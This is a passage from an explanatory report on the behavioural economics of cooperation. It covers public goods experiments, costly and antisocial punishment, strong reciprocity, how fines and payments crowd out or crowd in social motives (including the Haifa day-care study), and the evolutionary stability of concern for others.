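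Groups paid a smaller share of each instalment on time as a loan went on. The share rose by about 4 percentage points on average when a new loan began, even though the membership and terms were largely the same, and then fell again, faster than before. Learning about the contract is unlikely to explain the decline, because borrowers who had already repaid several loans would have had little left to learn. Sabin and colleagues also reject strategic behaviour and changes in people's ability to pay, and attribute the decline to waning motivation and effort. In interviews, borrowers described becoming "relaxed" and "tired of paying".

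Unlike anonymous players in a laboratory, these borrowers chose their own groups, put pressure on members who paid late, and wanted to borrow again. The lender's staff also reminded them of their responsibilities before each new loan. The rebounds show that cooperation can recover without any change in the underlying incentives, but not that borrowers cared about each other's payoffs.

### Caring about others or following a rule

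Even if Anna understands the game and knows that she can't influence anyone, she may still contribute because she thinks people should do their share. To find out what conditional cooperators are trying to do, Fallucchi and colleagues changed the game so that contributing the first few tokens raised a player's own earnings. In one version, a player earned the most by contributing 7 tokens, whatever the others did. Contributing fewer than 7 reduced everybody's earnings, including the player's own.

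Fallucchi and colleagues looked at the 27% of participants whose schedules in the standard game came closest to exact matching. In a typical schedule for the new version, these participants contributed 7 tokens whenever the others averaged less than 7, and matched the average when it was higher. Someone who copied others without understanding the game would have contributed 2 when the others averaged 2. Most of these participants therefore matched the others only when this made the group better off. In another version, the selfish contribution fell from 9 to 4 as the others contributed more. The typical schedule fell with it at first, then rose once matching became worthwhile for the group.

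So most people who matched others closely in the standard game seem to have understood the incentives and cooperated anyway. Inequity aversion does not explain their choices well. When the others contribute nothing, a player who puts in 7 tokens earns less than they do, and by Fehr and Schmidt's formula someone with α = 1 would stop at 4. Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that a social norm explains the behaviour better than inequity aversion, warm glow or confusion. A norm of matching others only when the group gains still depends on other people's payoffs, but a person can follow it without caring about those people.

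If people contribute because they care about others' payoffs, they should contribute more when each token benefits others more. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2024) tested this in two studies with 2,232 participants in total. In the simpler study, people in groups of four decided once how much to contribute, with a return of either 0.4 or 0.8 per token. The table shows what the higher return changes.

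| | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a token to the contributor | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Total benefit to the other three | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Weight w above which an altruist contributes | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| β above which an inequity-averse player matches others | 0.6 | 0.2 |

An altruist whose w lies between 1/12 and 1/2 should go from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Average contributions were instead 0.7 percentage points lower at the higher return, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4 points lower to 5.0 points higher. In a further treatment, Struwe and colleagues doubled the return but halved the number of tokens each person had. The share of tokens people contributed was 4.7 points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Their more complicated study added people who benefited from the public good but could not contribute to it,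 and doubling the return made no significant difference there either.

People contributed between 40% and 50% of their tokens on average, so they were not simply selfish. Most of them also don't seem to have chosen at random, since all had to answer questions about the cost and return of a token correctly before continuing, and those who expected more from others contributed more themselves. Expectations did not rise with the return, so a person who wanted to contribute about as much as the others had no reason to change their contribution when the return rose.

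Participants who said they wanted to increase the group's welfare contributed 24 percentage points more than the rest. But this difference did not vary significantly with the return. These people may well care about others but not weigh costs against benefits in the way the formulas assume.

The result may not apply to every social dilemma. Struwe and colleagues cite two studies of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperation rose strongly with the gains from mutual cooperation. Players in those games could only cooperate or defect, whereas members of a public goods group could contribute any amount, including a compromise such as half. Players in the prisoner's dilemmas also expected more cooperation from others when the gains were larger, so they may have cooperated more partly for that reason, and not only because they could do more good.

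In the 2025 version of their survey, Fehr and Charness maintain that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference and that only a minority are purely self-interested. They draw on public goods games and on many studies in which people simply divide money. Their conclusion is compatible with the answers from Lausanne, since someone who mainly wants to make money may still be willing to give some away.

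We can therefore reasonably accept that many people will give up money for a stranger when they understand the cost and expect nothing back. It is much less certain how many of them do so because they value the stranger's payoff. Some evidently respond to what the other person gains, such as the half of Charness and Rabin's participants who gave up a little money so that someone else would have much more. But a person who contributes half of her tokens regardless of how much good they do may be thinking mainly about what she ought to do.

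## Punishment and groups of mixed motives

Most people contribute more when others do, so the same person may give generously in one group and nothing in another. How a group of selfish and cooperative people behaves therefore depends on who influences whom, and on whether cooperators can do anything about free riders other than stop contributing.

### Paying to punish free riders

In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game in Zurich, each of the four players in a group had 20 tokens. Some rounds had a second stage, in which players saw what each member of their group had contributed and could assign any of them up to ten points. Each point took away 10% of what its target had earned in that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, three cost 4 and ten cost 30.

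The 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group, while others joined a new group every round. Even in the fixed groups, players could not track a particular member across rounds, because the computer listed the others' contributions in random order. The table shows average contributions in tokens.

| | New group every round | Same group throughout |
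|---|---|---|
| All rounds, no punishment | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| All rounds, punishment | 11.5 | 17.0 |
| Last round, no punishment | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Last round, punishment | 12.3 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. If all players were self-regarding and knew this about each other, the option to punish would make no difference. Nobody would pay to punish in the last round, so nobody would fear punishment then, and by backward induction the same holds in every earlier round.

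Players mostly punished those who had contributed less than the rest. In fixed groups, someone who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, losing about two thirds of that round's earnings. Fehr and Gächter report that when players who had contributed fewer than 20 tokens received punishment points, they contributed more in the next round in 89% of cases in fixed groups and 78% in changing groups.

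Their 2002 experiment set a simpler price for punishment. A player could give up 1 unit to take 3 from someone else, according to Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook illustration of the results. Contributions again rose over time with punishment and fell without it.

People punished free riders even in changing groups, where they were unlikely to meet the same free rider again, so hope of future gain does not explain the punishment. Contributions and punishment were much the same in further sessions where no two players met twice. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger, which cooperators felt more strongly the less a free rider had contributed. Someone who punishes in anger helps the free rider's future partners without necessarily caring about them.

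### Strong reciprocity

Strong reciprocity is the willingness to reward cooperators and punish defectors even when doing so leaves one worse off overall. Fehr and Fischbacher report evidence for both the rewarding and the punishing.

One experiment tested whether bystanders would punish a player for giving too little. The first player received 100 units and could give any amount to a second player, who had none. A third player had 50 units and could spend some of them to punish the first, who lost 3 units for every unit spent. Transfers below 50 were punished by 55% of the third players, although the transfers did not affect their own earnings. They punished more heavily when the transfer was smaller.

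Fehr and Fischbacher illustrate how people reward others with exchanges in which two players start with 10 units each and the experimenter doubles whatever one sends to the other. The second player decides after the first and gains nothing by sending anything back. More than half of second players still send something back, and they send more when they have received more.

### The second-order free-rider problem

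Punishment can make cooperation profitable for a selfish player. Suppose Ben keeps his 20 tokens while the other three members of his group contribute everything. Each punisher spends 3 tokens to punish him, and each token spent takes 3 from him.

| Punishers | Ben's fine | Ben's payoff if he keeps his tokens | Ben's payoff if he contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44 | 32 |
| 1 | 9 | 35 | 32 |
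| 2 | 18 | 26 | 32 |
| 3 | 27 | 17 | 32 |

With two punishers, Ben does better by contributing. Keeping his tokens gains him 12 before any fine, whatever the others do, so the same threat would work on a second selfish member. Even one punisher could get three selfish members to contribute if they knew she would spend 5 tokens on each free rider, and she would then never have to spend them. If they doubted her, carrying out the threat could cost her 15 tokens in a single round.

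A self-regarding agent would prefer to leave punishment to someone else. If Anna spends 5 tokens to punish Ben and he contributes 20 in the next round as a result, she gains 8 from his contribution, a net gain of 3. If Carla punishes him instead, Anna gains the full 8. Carla has the same reason to leave the punishment to Anna.

Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem. Punishing is a contribution to a public good, so people can contribute to the project and still free ride on those who enforce contributions. The group could punish members who fail to punish, but then someone has to bear the burden of that punishment too. Strong reciprocity can solve the problem because some people are willing to punish without getting anything in return, though this leaves open how that willingness could have evolved.

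### How free riders undo cooperation

Without punishment, cooperators can respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which also hurts the other contributors. Suppose three members of a group each match the average that the others contributed in the previous round, and the fourth never contributes. If the three start at 20 tokens each, they each contribute 13.3 in the second round, 8.9 in the third, 5.9 in the fourth and less than 3 by the sixth.

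Contributions can also fall when nobody is a complete free rider. If all four members wanted to give half as much as the others, their contributions would fall from 20 tokens to 10, then 5, then 2.5. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) attribute the decline to this kind of imperfect matching. The black-box experiments suggest that learning about the payoffs may also contribute.

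Fehr and Schmidt worked out how many free riders a group can tolerate if the other members dislike inequality. In a group of *n*, their formula multiplies α by how far a player is behind the other members on average, and β by how far she is ahead of them on average. Suppose *k* members contribute nothing, everyone else contributes the same amount, and each token contributed returns *a* to every member.

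If Anna contributes one token less, she saves 1 − a. She also reduces each free rider's lead over her by 1, but moves 1 ahead of each of the other contributors. She has no reason to cut her contribution if

β(n − 1 − k) / (n − 1) ≥ (1 − a) + αk / (n − 1),

which simplifies to

k / (n − 1) ≤ (a + β − 1) / (α + β).

The right-hand side is always less than a/2, because α ≥ β and β < 1 in their model. Nobody therefore contributes in equilibrium if free riders make up more than a fraction a/2 of a member's companions. In the Zurich game a/2 is 0.2, and one free rider is a third of Anna's three companions, which is enough to stop everyone contributing, however much the others dislike inequality.

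A group of ten with the same return could sustain contributions despite one free rider, but not two. Even with one, the other nine would need strong preferences. Values of 0.9 for both α and β would be enough, but not if β were only 0.7.

### Which minority prevails

Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that the rules of the interaction determine whether a few selfish people undermine cooperation or a few strong reciprocators enforce it. If cooperators can only withdraw their own contributions, a small selfish minority can make zero cooperation the only equilibrium. If they can punish free riders directly, a minority of strong reciprocators can force a selfish majority to contribute. So a group that cooperates little may still contain many cooperative people.

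Fehr and Gächter's experiment supports this, because the same participants played both with and without punishment. In the sessions that began without punishment, contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced it. In the sessions that began with punishment, contributions dropped as soon as the experimenters removed it.

But cooperative people will not necessarily punish. Suppose Anna, who dislikes inequality, and two others have contributed all their tokens, while Ben has kept his. If Anna alone pays 1 token to take 3 from Ben, she reduces his lead over her by 2 but falls 1 behind each of the other contributors. The effects on inequality cancel out, so her utility falls by 1, whatever her α. If the other contributors are each paying 1 token as well, she joins them when α + β is at least 1.5. By this formula, people may be conditional punishers as well as conditional cooperators.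 Anna would punish alone if her α were at least 1 and each token she paid took 6 from Ben, so a minority's power depends on how much it can take from a target for each token it spends.

### Average effects of punishment and reward

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 comparisons from 76 papers. It measured the effects of punishment and reward by d, the difference between average cooperation with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation. Punishment had a d of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.80) and reward had a d of 0.51 (0.31 to 0.70). The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

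If cooperation is normally distributed, a d of 0.70 means that the average person facing possible punishment cooperates more than about 76% of people who do not face it. But the true effect of punishment varied greatly between experiments, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.53. If these effects were also normally distributed, punishment would reduce cooperation in about 9% of settings.

Some of this variation depends on the rules. Punishment worked better when people stayed in the same group than when they changed groups or met only once. Cooperation also rose as Nikiforakis and Normann increased the amount a target lost for each unit a punisher spent, with effect sizes (d) from 0.50 to 2.24 across their four comparisons. Incentives worked better when they were costly to provide, which Balliet and colleagues had predicted because paying for them suggests concern for the group. Whether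 the incentives came from other players or a central authority made no significant difference.

Reward and punishment had similar effects on cooperation, but their costs can differ greatly. Fehr and Fischbacher point out that when most people cooperate, rewards become expensive, while a believable threat of punishment costs almost nothing. These effect sizes don't include such costs, so an incentive with a large d can still leave a group poorer.

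### Punishing people who cooperate

Punishers do not always target free riders. Even in Zurich, some people who had contributed more than average received punishment points. In a questionnaire, participants suggested several reasons, including mistakes, a wish to earn more than others, and revenge. Some free riders apparently expected cooperators to punish them and punished the cooperators at the same time. Others may have wanted revenge for punishment in an earlier round, although they could not tell who had punished them.

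*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In many places, participants punished people who behaved cooperatively, which the paper calls "antisocial punishment". In some of the 16 groups, high contributors received as much punishment as low contributors.

*Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* contrasts cities such as Boston, Melbourne and Chengdu, where students quickly benefited from mutual contributions, with cities such as Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, where many paid to punish people more generous than themselves. The table gives the effect of punishment on contributions in these seven cities, as calculated by Balliet and colleagues.

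| City | Effect of punishment, d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 2.14 | 1.58 to 2.71 |
| Boston | 1.36 | 1.00 to 1.72 |
| Chengdu | 1.23 | 0.96 to 1.49 |
| Minsk | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.80 |
| Istanbul | 0.33 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Muscat | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Athens | −0.16 | −0.46 to 0.14 |

Punishment clearly raised contributions in 12 of the 16 groups and had no clear effect in the other four. A minority willing to pay for punishment can therefore enforce cooperation only if most punishment falls on free riders. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. They concluded that a group benefits from opportunities to punish only when strong social norms support cooperation.

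Herbert Gintis, an economist who helped develop the idea of strong reciprocity, linked these results to democracy. He noted that six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment also ranked high for civil liberties, political rights and press freedom. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out, however, that China ranked low on such measures but had relatively little antisocial punishment. With only 16 groups of participants, it is hard to tell which differences between countries matter.

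### Losses and retaliation

Punishment reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the punished. When Anna spends 3 tokens to take 9 from Ben, the group loses 12. Each additional token contributed adds a net 0.6 to the group's earnings, so Ben would have to contribute 20 more tokens in total, in this round or later ones, for the group to break even.

In the Zurich experiment, punishment at first reduced average earnings. Fehr and Gächter found that groups with fixed membership earned more with punishment than without it from round 4 onwards, and about 20% more in the last round. Groups with changing membership earned more only in the last two rounds, and about 10% more in the last. Punishment is therefore more likely to raise earnings in long relationships. For an experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, Balliet and colleagues calculate that punishment had an effect size on contributions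 of 0.71 over 10 rounds and 1.95 over 50. These figures do not measure its effect on earnings.

Punishing someone costs more if they retaliate. Fehr and Gächter's players learned how many points they had received but not from whom, and had no further chance to respond in the same round. If Ben could identify Anna and spend 3 tokens on punishing her in return, she would lose 9 tokens on top of the 3 she had already spent. Fear of this could deter people from punishing free riders. Balliet and colleagues cite experiments in which sanctions provoked costly retaliation, and others in which sanctions undermined trust or weakened existing motives for cooperating.

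### Punishment outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that we may learn little from these experiments about how people sustain cooperation elsewhere. People will pay to punish others when an experimenter gives them the means, but Guala found little evidence that individuals often make sacrifices to punish others in everyday life, especially for wrongs done to a third party.

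Defenders of strong reciprocity replied that effective punishment is hard to observe because people who expect it behave well, as the three selfish players in the example above do when they believe one punisher's threat. Guala objected that his opponents were counting both the presence and the absence of punishment as evidence for their view.

Anthropologists have described communities that do punish free riders. Among the Turkana, herders in East Africa, the community discusses whether a man who showed cowardice in combat has broken a rule. If it decides that he has, men of his age group, including some he has not harmed, beat him. But critics question whether these men lose much by taking part.

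Gintis and Fehr accept that high-cost punishment is relatively infrequent, but they think this is because strong reciprocity is so common. They also think coordinated punishment still depends on individuals who are motivated to take part. This motive may not need to be very strong when people coordinate. Making Ben contribute takes a fine of more than 12 tokens, which costs a lone punisher more than 4. Three people acting together would pay only about 1.4 each, and Ben would find it harder to retaliate against all three.

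Guala's objection is persuasive as long as nobody can observe the threat of punishment. To test whether the threat affects cooperation, researchers would need cases in which people lose the ability to punish while little else changes. Fehr and Gächter created such a case in the laboratory, and contributions fell at once. A similar fall in a real community would suggest that people had been cooperating partly because they feared punishment, even if they had rarely seen any.

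## When payments and fines weaken the will to cooperate

A large enough fine makes a selfish free rider contribute. Many other people already have some reason to contribute, and a fine or payment can weaken or strengthen it. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives often change people's other motives, which violates an assumption they call separability. An incentive crowds out other motives when it weakens them, and crowds them in when it strengthens them.

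### Adding a payment to concern for others

Suppose an outsider pays Anna an amount s for cooperating in the donation game. If she gives Ben's payoff a weight w, cooperating changes her utility by 3w + s − 1, so she cooperates when

3w + s > 1.

With w = 0.2, Ben's gain is worth 0.6 to her, and any payment above 0.4 makes up the difference. A fine of s for defecting would have the same effect. The two motives add together because the payment is worth the same to her however much she cares about Ben.

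Now suppose that any payment, however small, makes Anna care less about Ben, so that her weight falls to w(1 − k). She then cooperates when

3w(1 − k) + s > 1.

The payment makes cooperating less attractive to her whenever s is below 3wk. If w = 0.4, she cooperates without payment because 1.2 is more than 1. If k = 1/2 and the outsider offers 0.2, her total is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so she defects. She would cooperate if the payment exceeded 0.4.

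Some people cooperate only if they are paid, so a large payment can raise cooperation above its original level. In the table, people's weights are assumed to be spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

| Payment s | Cooperating if motives add | Cooperating if any payment halves w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 83% | 67% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

When payment halves people's concern for others, payments below 0.5 reduce cooperation and payments above 0.5 increase it.

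Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this a categorical effect, because it depends only on whether there is an incentive. In a marginal effect, the weight falls further as the payment grows, for example to w(1 − ms). If 3wm is above 1, every increase in the payment makes Anna less willing to cooperate. In both cases, people who care more about others have more concern to lose, and someone with w = 0 has none. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite three experiments in which crowding out was greater among people with stronger social preferences.

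### Incentives that work less well than they should

An incentive can crowd out other motives and still increase cooperation. Irlenbusch and Ruchala had 192 German students play a public goods game in which the highest contributor in a team sometimes received a bonus. Selfish players would have contributed something even without a bonus, unlike in the Zurich game. The table compares average contributions with two predictions that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report.

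| Bonus | Prediction for selfish players | Prediction if motives add | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | – | 37.0 |
| 12 | 30 | 42.0 | 38.3 |
| 60 | 50 | 62.0 | 53.1 |

The large bonus raised contributions by 16 units, but they would have risen by 25 if the bonus had simply added to the students' other motives. The students had given 12 units more than selfish players would, but with the large bonus they gave only 3 more. The small bonus made no significant difference.

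From these figures, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the mere presence of a bonus removed 21% of the contributions that self-interest could not explain, and that each further unit of bonus raised contributions by 0.31 units instead of 0.42. These estimates assume a straight line between only two bonus levels. They also assume that the 12 extra units reflect social preferences, although experiments with computer partners suggest that confusion can produce extra contributions too.

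### The day-care fine

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 1998 field experiment on late pickups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 16:00, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The parents' contract specified no consequence for lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini recorded late pickups for four weeks, after which six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was roughly the price of half an hour's childcare.

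After 12 weeks, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre per week, calculated from the published counts.

| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, fine withdrawn | 18.7 | 8.3 |

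Late pickups more than doubled under the fine and stayed at that level after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. In one, parents at first saw the teacher as a kind person whose patience they should not abuse. The fine turned her extra time into a service with a price, which they could buy as often as they liked without feeling guilty. This explains the increase but not why it lasted, since parents might have gone back to treating her time as a favour once the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore suggest a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

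Their other explanation assumes that the parents are entirely selfish. Before the fine, parents did not know how the owner would react to frequent lateness, and she might have excluded their child. The fine led them to believe she would do nothing worse than charge them 10 shekels, which was less than the extra time was worth to them. They still believed this after she withdrew the fine, so they had no reason to become punctual again. On this account, the fine made parents less afraid of the owner's reaction, not less considerate towards the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data cannot rule out either explanation.

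Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment with ten centres over 18 weeks. They found that lateness rose again under a 10-shekel fine, and rose further after the fine was removed. This time they recorded each family separately, and the increase was larger among families who had often been late before. If the fine weakened parents' consideration for the teachers, we might have expected the most considerate parents to change most, though some of them may have had no wish to be late anyway.

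When people in an online survey imagined being day-care parents, a fine made them less willing to be late, and the effect ended when the fine was removed. Answers about an imaginary fine are weaker evidence than records of real pickups, but they suggest the Haifa result may depend on circumstances.

### Four ways to change a motive

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes identify four mechanisms that could explain crowding out. Many experiments fit more than one, and few were designed to distinguish between them.

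An incentive can reveal something about the person who chose it. Fehr and Rockenbach had 238 German students play the trust game, in which an investor sends money and a trustee decides how much to return. The investor also named the amount they wanted back, and in some sessions could threaten a fine for returning less. For any given transfer, trustees returned less when the investor threatened the fine, and more when the investor could have threatened it but didn't. Only a third of investors who had the option made no threat, and they earned 50% more than those who did. Trustees may have taken the threat as a sign of distrust or greed.

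Yet Houser and colleagues found that a threatened fine could reduce returns even when the experimenters had imposed it, if the investor asked for a lot relative to the size of the fine. An unwelcome message from the investor cannot explain that result. Trustees may instead have taken the fine as a sign of what kind of situation they were in. This kind of framing fits about half of the 50 experiments, more than any other mechanism. Heyman and Ariely asked people how willing they would be to help a stranger load a sofa into a van. People were less willing for a small payment than for nothing, but more willing for a moderate one. In their other tests, students worked less hard for a little cash than for no reward, while a little candy made no difference. When the experimenters mentioned the candy's cash value, students again worked less hard than for no reward. Mentioning money seems to have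 made them think of the task as a market transaction.

People may also resent losing control over their own choices. Warneken and Tomasello found that children under two readily helped an adult reach an object, but that their rate of helping fell by 40% after they had received a toy for it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes argue that the children are unlikely to have learned anything bad about the adult from the reward, and that it probably changed helping from something they chose to do into something they did to comply. This evidence is indirect, since the children may have come to expect a toy. But close supervision and arbitrary deadlines, which involve no payment, similarly reduce people's motivation to do things they enjoy.

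These three mechanisms may end when the incentive does, but the fourth changes which preferences people acquire. In a model by Hwang and Bowles, people tend to adopt traits that seem common as well as traits that pay. Suppose 60% of citizens contribute out of public spirit, and a subsidy leads observers to attribute a quarter of these contributions to money. Public spirit then seems to motivate only 45% of citizens, so people who imitate the majority start to abandon it. The subsidy also makes contributing less expensive, so its net effect on public spirit can be positive or negative.

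Such learning takes years, far longer than an experiment lasts. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes therefore look for effects that persist after an incentive ends, though they acknowledge that these usually have other possible explanations. The day-care study found such an effect, but the parents' discovery that the owner was lenient could also explain it.

### Payment and the signal of generosity

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole suggested that payment can discourage generosity by making it harder to recognise. People who see Anna help without pay conclude that she is generous, but if she is paid, they may think she did it for the money.

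Suppose Anna values a reputation for generosity at 0.9 if others are certain that she is generous, and proportionally less if they are unsure. If someone offers her 0.2 to help Ben, and observers suspect that a third of those who help are doing it for the money, the value of her reputation falls to 0.6. She gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, so the payment makes helping less attractive even though she cares about Ben as much as before. If nobody could see her, the payment would make helping more attractive. But a concern for self-image could have the same discouraging effect in private, if payment left her less sure of her own motives.

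In a study by Ariely, Bracha and Meier, 161 American students worked on a task to raise money for charity. When others could see their choices and the cause was good, students put in substantially less effort if they were also paid. When their choices were private, payment increased their effort. Payment therefore seems to have made it harder for students to show generosity, without weakening their wish to help.

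Mellström and Johannesson invited 262 Swedish students to take a health examination so that they could become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment and 30% with it. When the women could give the payment to charity, the negative effect disappeared. This fits the signalling account, because giving the money away shows that a person did not volunteer for the money. The account does not explain why payment made no difference among men.

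### When a fine increases concern for others

Incentives can also increase cooperation by more than their material value would suggest, an effect called crowding in. About 31% of the experiments that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed showed some crowding in. In one of them, Juan Camilo Cardenas had rural Colombians who relied on shared natural resources play a game in which they extracted from a common resource. Without fines, they took 44% less than the selfish amount, meaning the amount that would have earned each player the most. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than the selfish amount, recalculated to include the fine.

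Raising the fine had almost no further effect. Cardenas concluded that the fine had worked as a signal that alerted people to their shared interest. The experimenters had also announced the best level of extraction for the group, which may account for part of the effect. People restrained themselves even more when there was no fine but they could talk to each other.

By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, villagers who faced fines but were rarely inspected became more self-interested and did not reduce overuse in the long run.

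### Performance is a different outcome

Reviews of particular experiments can mislead if journals prefer striking or statistically significant results. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this publication bias in 1,568 estimates from 44 published economics studies. By one method, significant positive results were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

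Cala and colleagues converted the estimates to partial correlations, which measure how closely incentives and performance are related after allowing for other factors. A value of 0 means no relationship, and they treat values below about 0.07 as negligible. The table gives their estimates after correcting for publication bias and differences between studies.

| Type of evidence | Corrected correlation | 95% confidence interval |
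|---|---|---|
| Field experiments | −0.009 | −0.080 to 0.063 |
| Laboratory experiments | 0.072 | 0.004 to 0.141 |
| Charity and other prosocial behaviour | −0.022 | −0.090 to 0.046 |

Most of this evidence is not about cooperation. "Performance" includes school grades, success in games and output at work, and a pupil who studies harder for a cash prize isn't necessarily helping anyone else. The category of prosocial behaviour, which includes blood donations and gifts to charity, is closest to cooperation as this report defines it, but it too mixes very different activities.

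An average effect near zero does not show that crowding out occurred either. Incentives may have little effect on anything, their direct effect may offset the damage to other motives, or they may help in some settings and harm in others. Payment was about equally ineffective for interesting and uninteresting tasks, which Cala and colleagues find hard to reconcile with the theory that payment displaces enjoyment.

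Incentives appear much more effective in laboratory social dilemmas. Balliet and colleagues found an effect size of 0.51 for rewards, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.25 when the groups compared are the same size. The link between contributing and being rewarded is very clear in those experiments, whereas pupils offered money for better grades may not know how to improve them.

### Designs that preserve other motives

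A fine seems less likely to backfire when people see it as a way of supporting cooperation. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point to public goods games in which group members pay to fine free riders. Because imposing a fine costs them money, others have less reason to suspect them of greed.

A sanction can also help when it is available but not used. In a trust game that Fehr and List ran with Costa Rican chief executives and students, pairs earned the most in total when the investor could threaten a fine but chose not to, and the least when the investor threatened one. The wording of incentives matters too. Fehr and Gächter found that incentives in an employment game reduced workers' effort more when described as deductions from pay than when described as bonuses.

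The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine took several precautions when it introduced fines for late pickups at its 32 children's leisure centres in 2013. It included parents in the group that designed the scheme, and justified the fines by the trouble lateness caused staff rather than by its financial cost. Fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of almost 40%.

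Deschamps and Pénin attribute the success to this combination. But every centre introduced the fines at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and we cannot tell how much each feature contributed. The threat of exclusion may have been particularly important. Parents in Haifa may have become less punctual because they learned that nothing worse than a small fine would happen, whereas parents in Asnières risked exclusion.

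## Why concern for others could survive selection

If Anna cares enough about Ben to help him in a one-shot game, she gets 1 less than if she had defected. Suppose people with higher payoffs have more children, or more imitators, who acquire the same preferences. In a large population where partners meet at random and a share x of people cooperate, cooperators average 3x − 1 and defectors 3x. Defectors get 1 more on average whatever x is, so people who care about others should become rarer and eventually disappear.

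Selection can produce people who want something other than high payoffs. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, describes preferences as the proximate driver of behaviour and selection as the ultimate one. People inherit preferences, choose according to them, and have more or fewer successors depending on the resulting payoffs. A preference is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone has it, people with it earn higher payoffs than any rare newcomers with a different preference. Concern for others can be stable only if those who have it recover what they give away.

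### Helping relatives

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton observed that a gene can spread if its carriers help other carriers. Let c and b now stand for numbers of offspring, and let r be the relatedness of helper and recipient, which is roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same copy of a gene from a recent common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. A gene that leads people to help loses c copies through the helper and gains rb copies, on average, through the recipient. It spreads when rb > c, or

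r > c/b.

Hamilton's rule states that selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is the probability that the relative shares the helper's gene through common descent. If c = 1 and b = 3, selection favours helping a full sibling (r = 0.5), because rb is 1.5, but not a half-sibling (r = 0.25), because rb is only 0.75. The benefit shrinks if relatives live close together and compete for the same food or land, since one brother's additional children may then displace another's.

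Hamilton's rule does not explain why people help strangers, whose relatedness (r) is close to 0. People might still do so if they could not tell strangers from relatives. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, reject this explanation because people, like other primates, treat kin differently and usually have stronger feelings about them. Parents favour their own children even when raising them in the same household as someone else's.

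### Motives that others can see

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that having a conscience can benefit a person if others can detect it. Someone who would feel bad about cheating is a safer partner than someone who wouldn't, and so gets opportunities that a known cheat does not.

Suppose a share x of the population is fair-minded, meaning they dislike inequality enough to cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate, and the rest are selfish. The table gives average payoffs in one-shot donation games between random partners, assuming that fair-minded people cooperate unless they can see that their partner is selfish.

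| | Preferences visible | Preferences hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair-minded** | 2x | 3x − 1 |
| **Selfish** | 0 | 3x |

When preferences are visible, fair-minded people cooperate only with each other and always do better than selfish people. When preferences are hidden, selfish people get a payoff 1 higher than fair-minded people, just as unconditional defectors do.

Hidden fair-mindedness need not die out completely. With the weights used earlier (α = 0.6 and β = 0.4), fair-minded people cooperate only if they are at least 85% confident that their partner will cooperate. Once their share of the population falls below 85%, they defect too. Everyone then gets 0, so selection stops working against fair-mindedness, which survives without affecting what anyone does. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya reached a general result of this kind in 2007. As Alger and Weibull summarise it, if preferences are hidden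 and partners meet at random, evolution leads to a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. In the donation game, that equilibrium is mutual defection.

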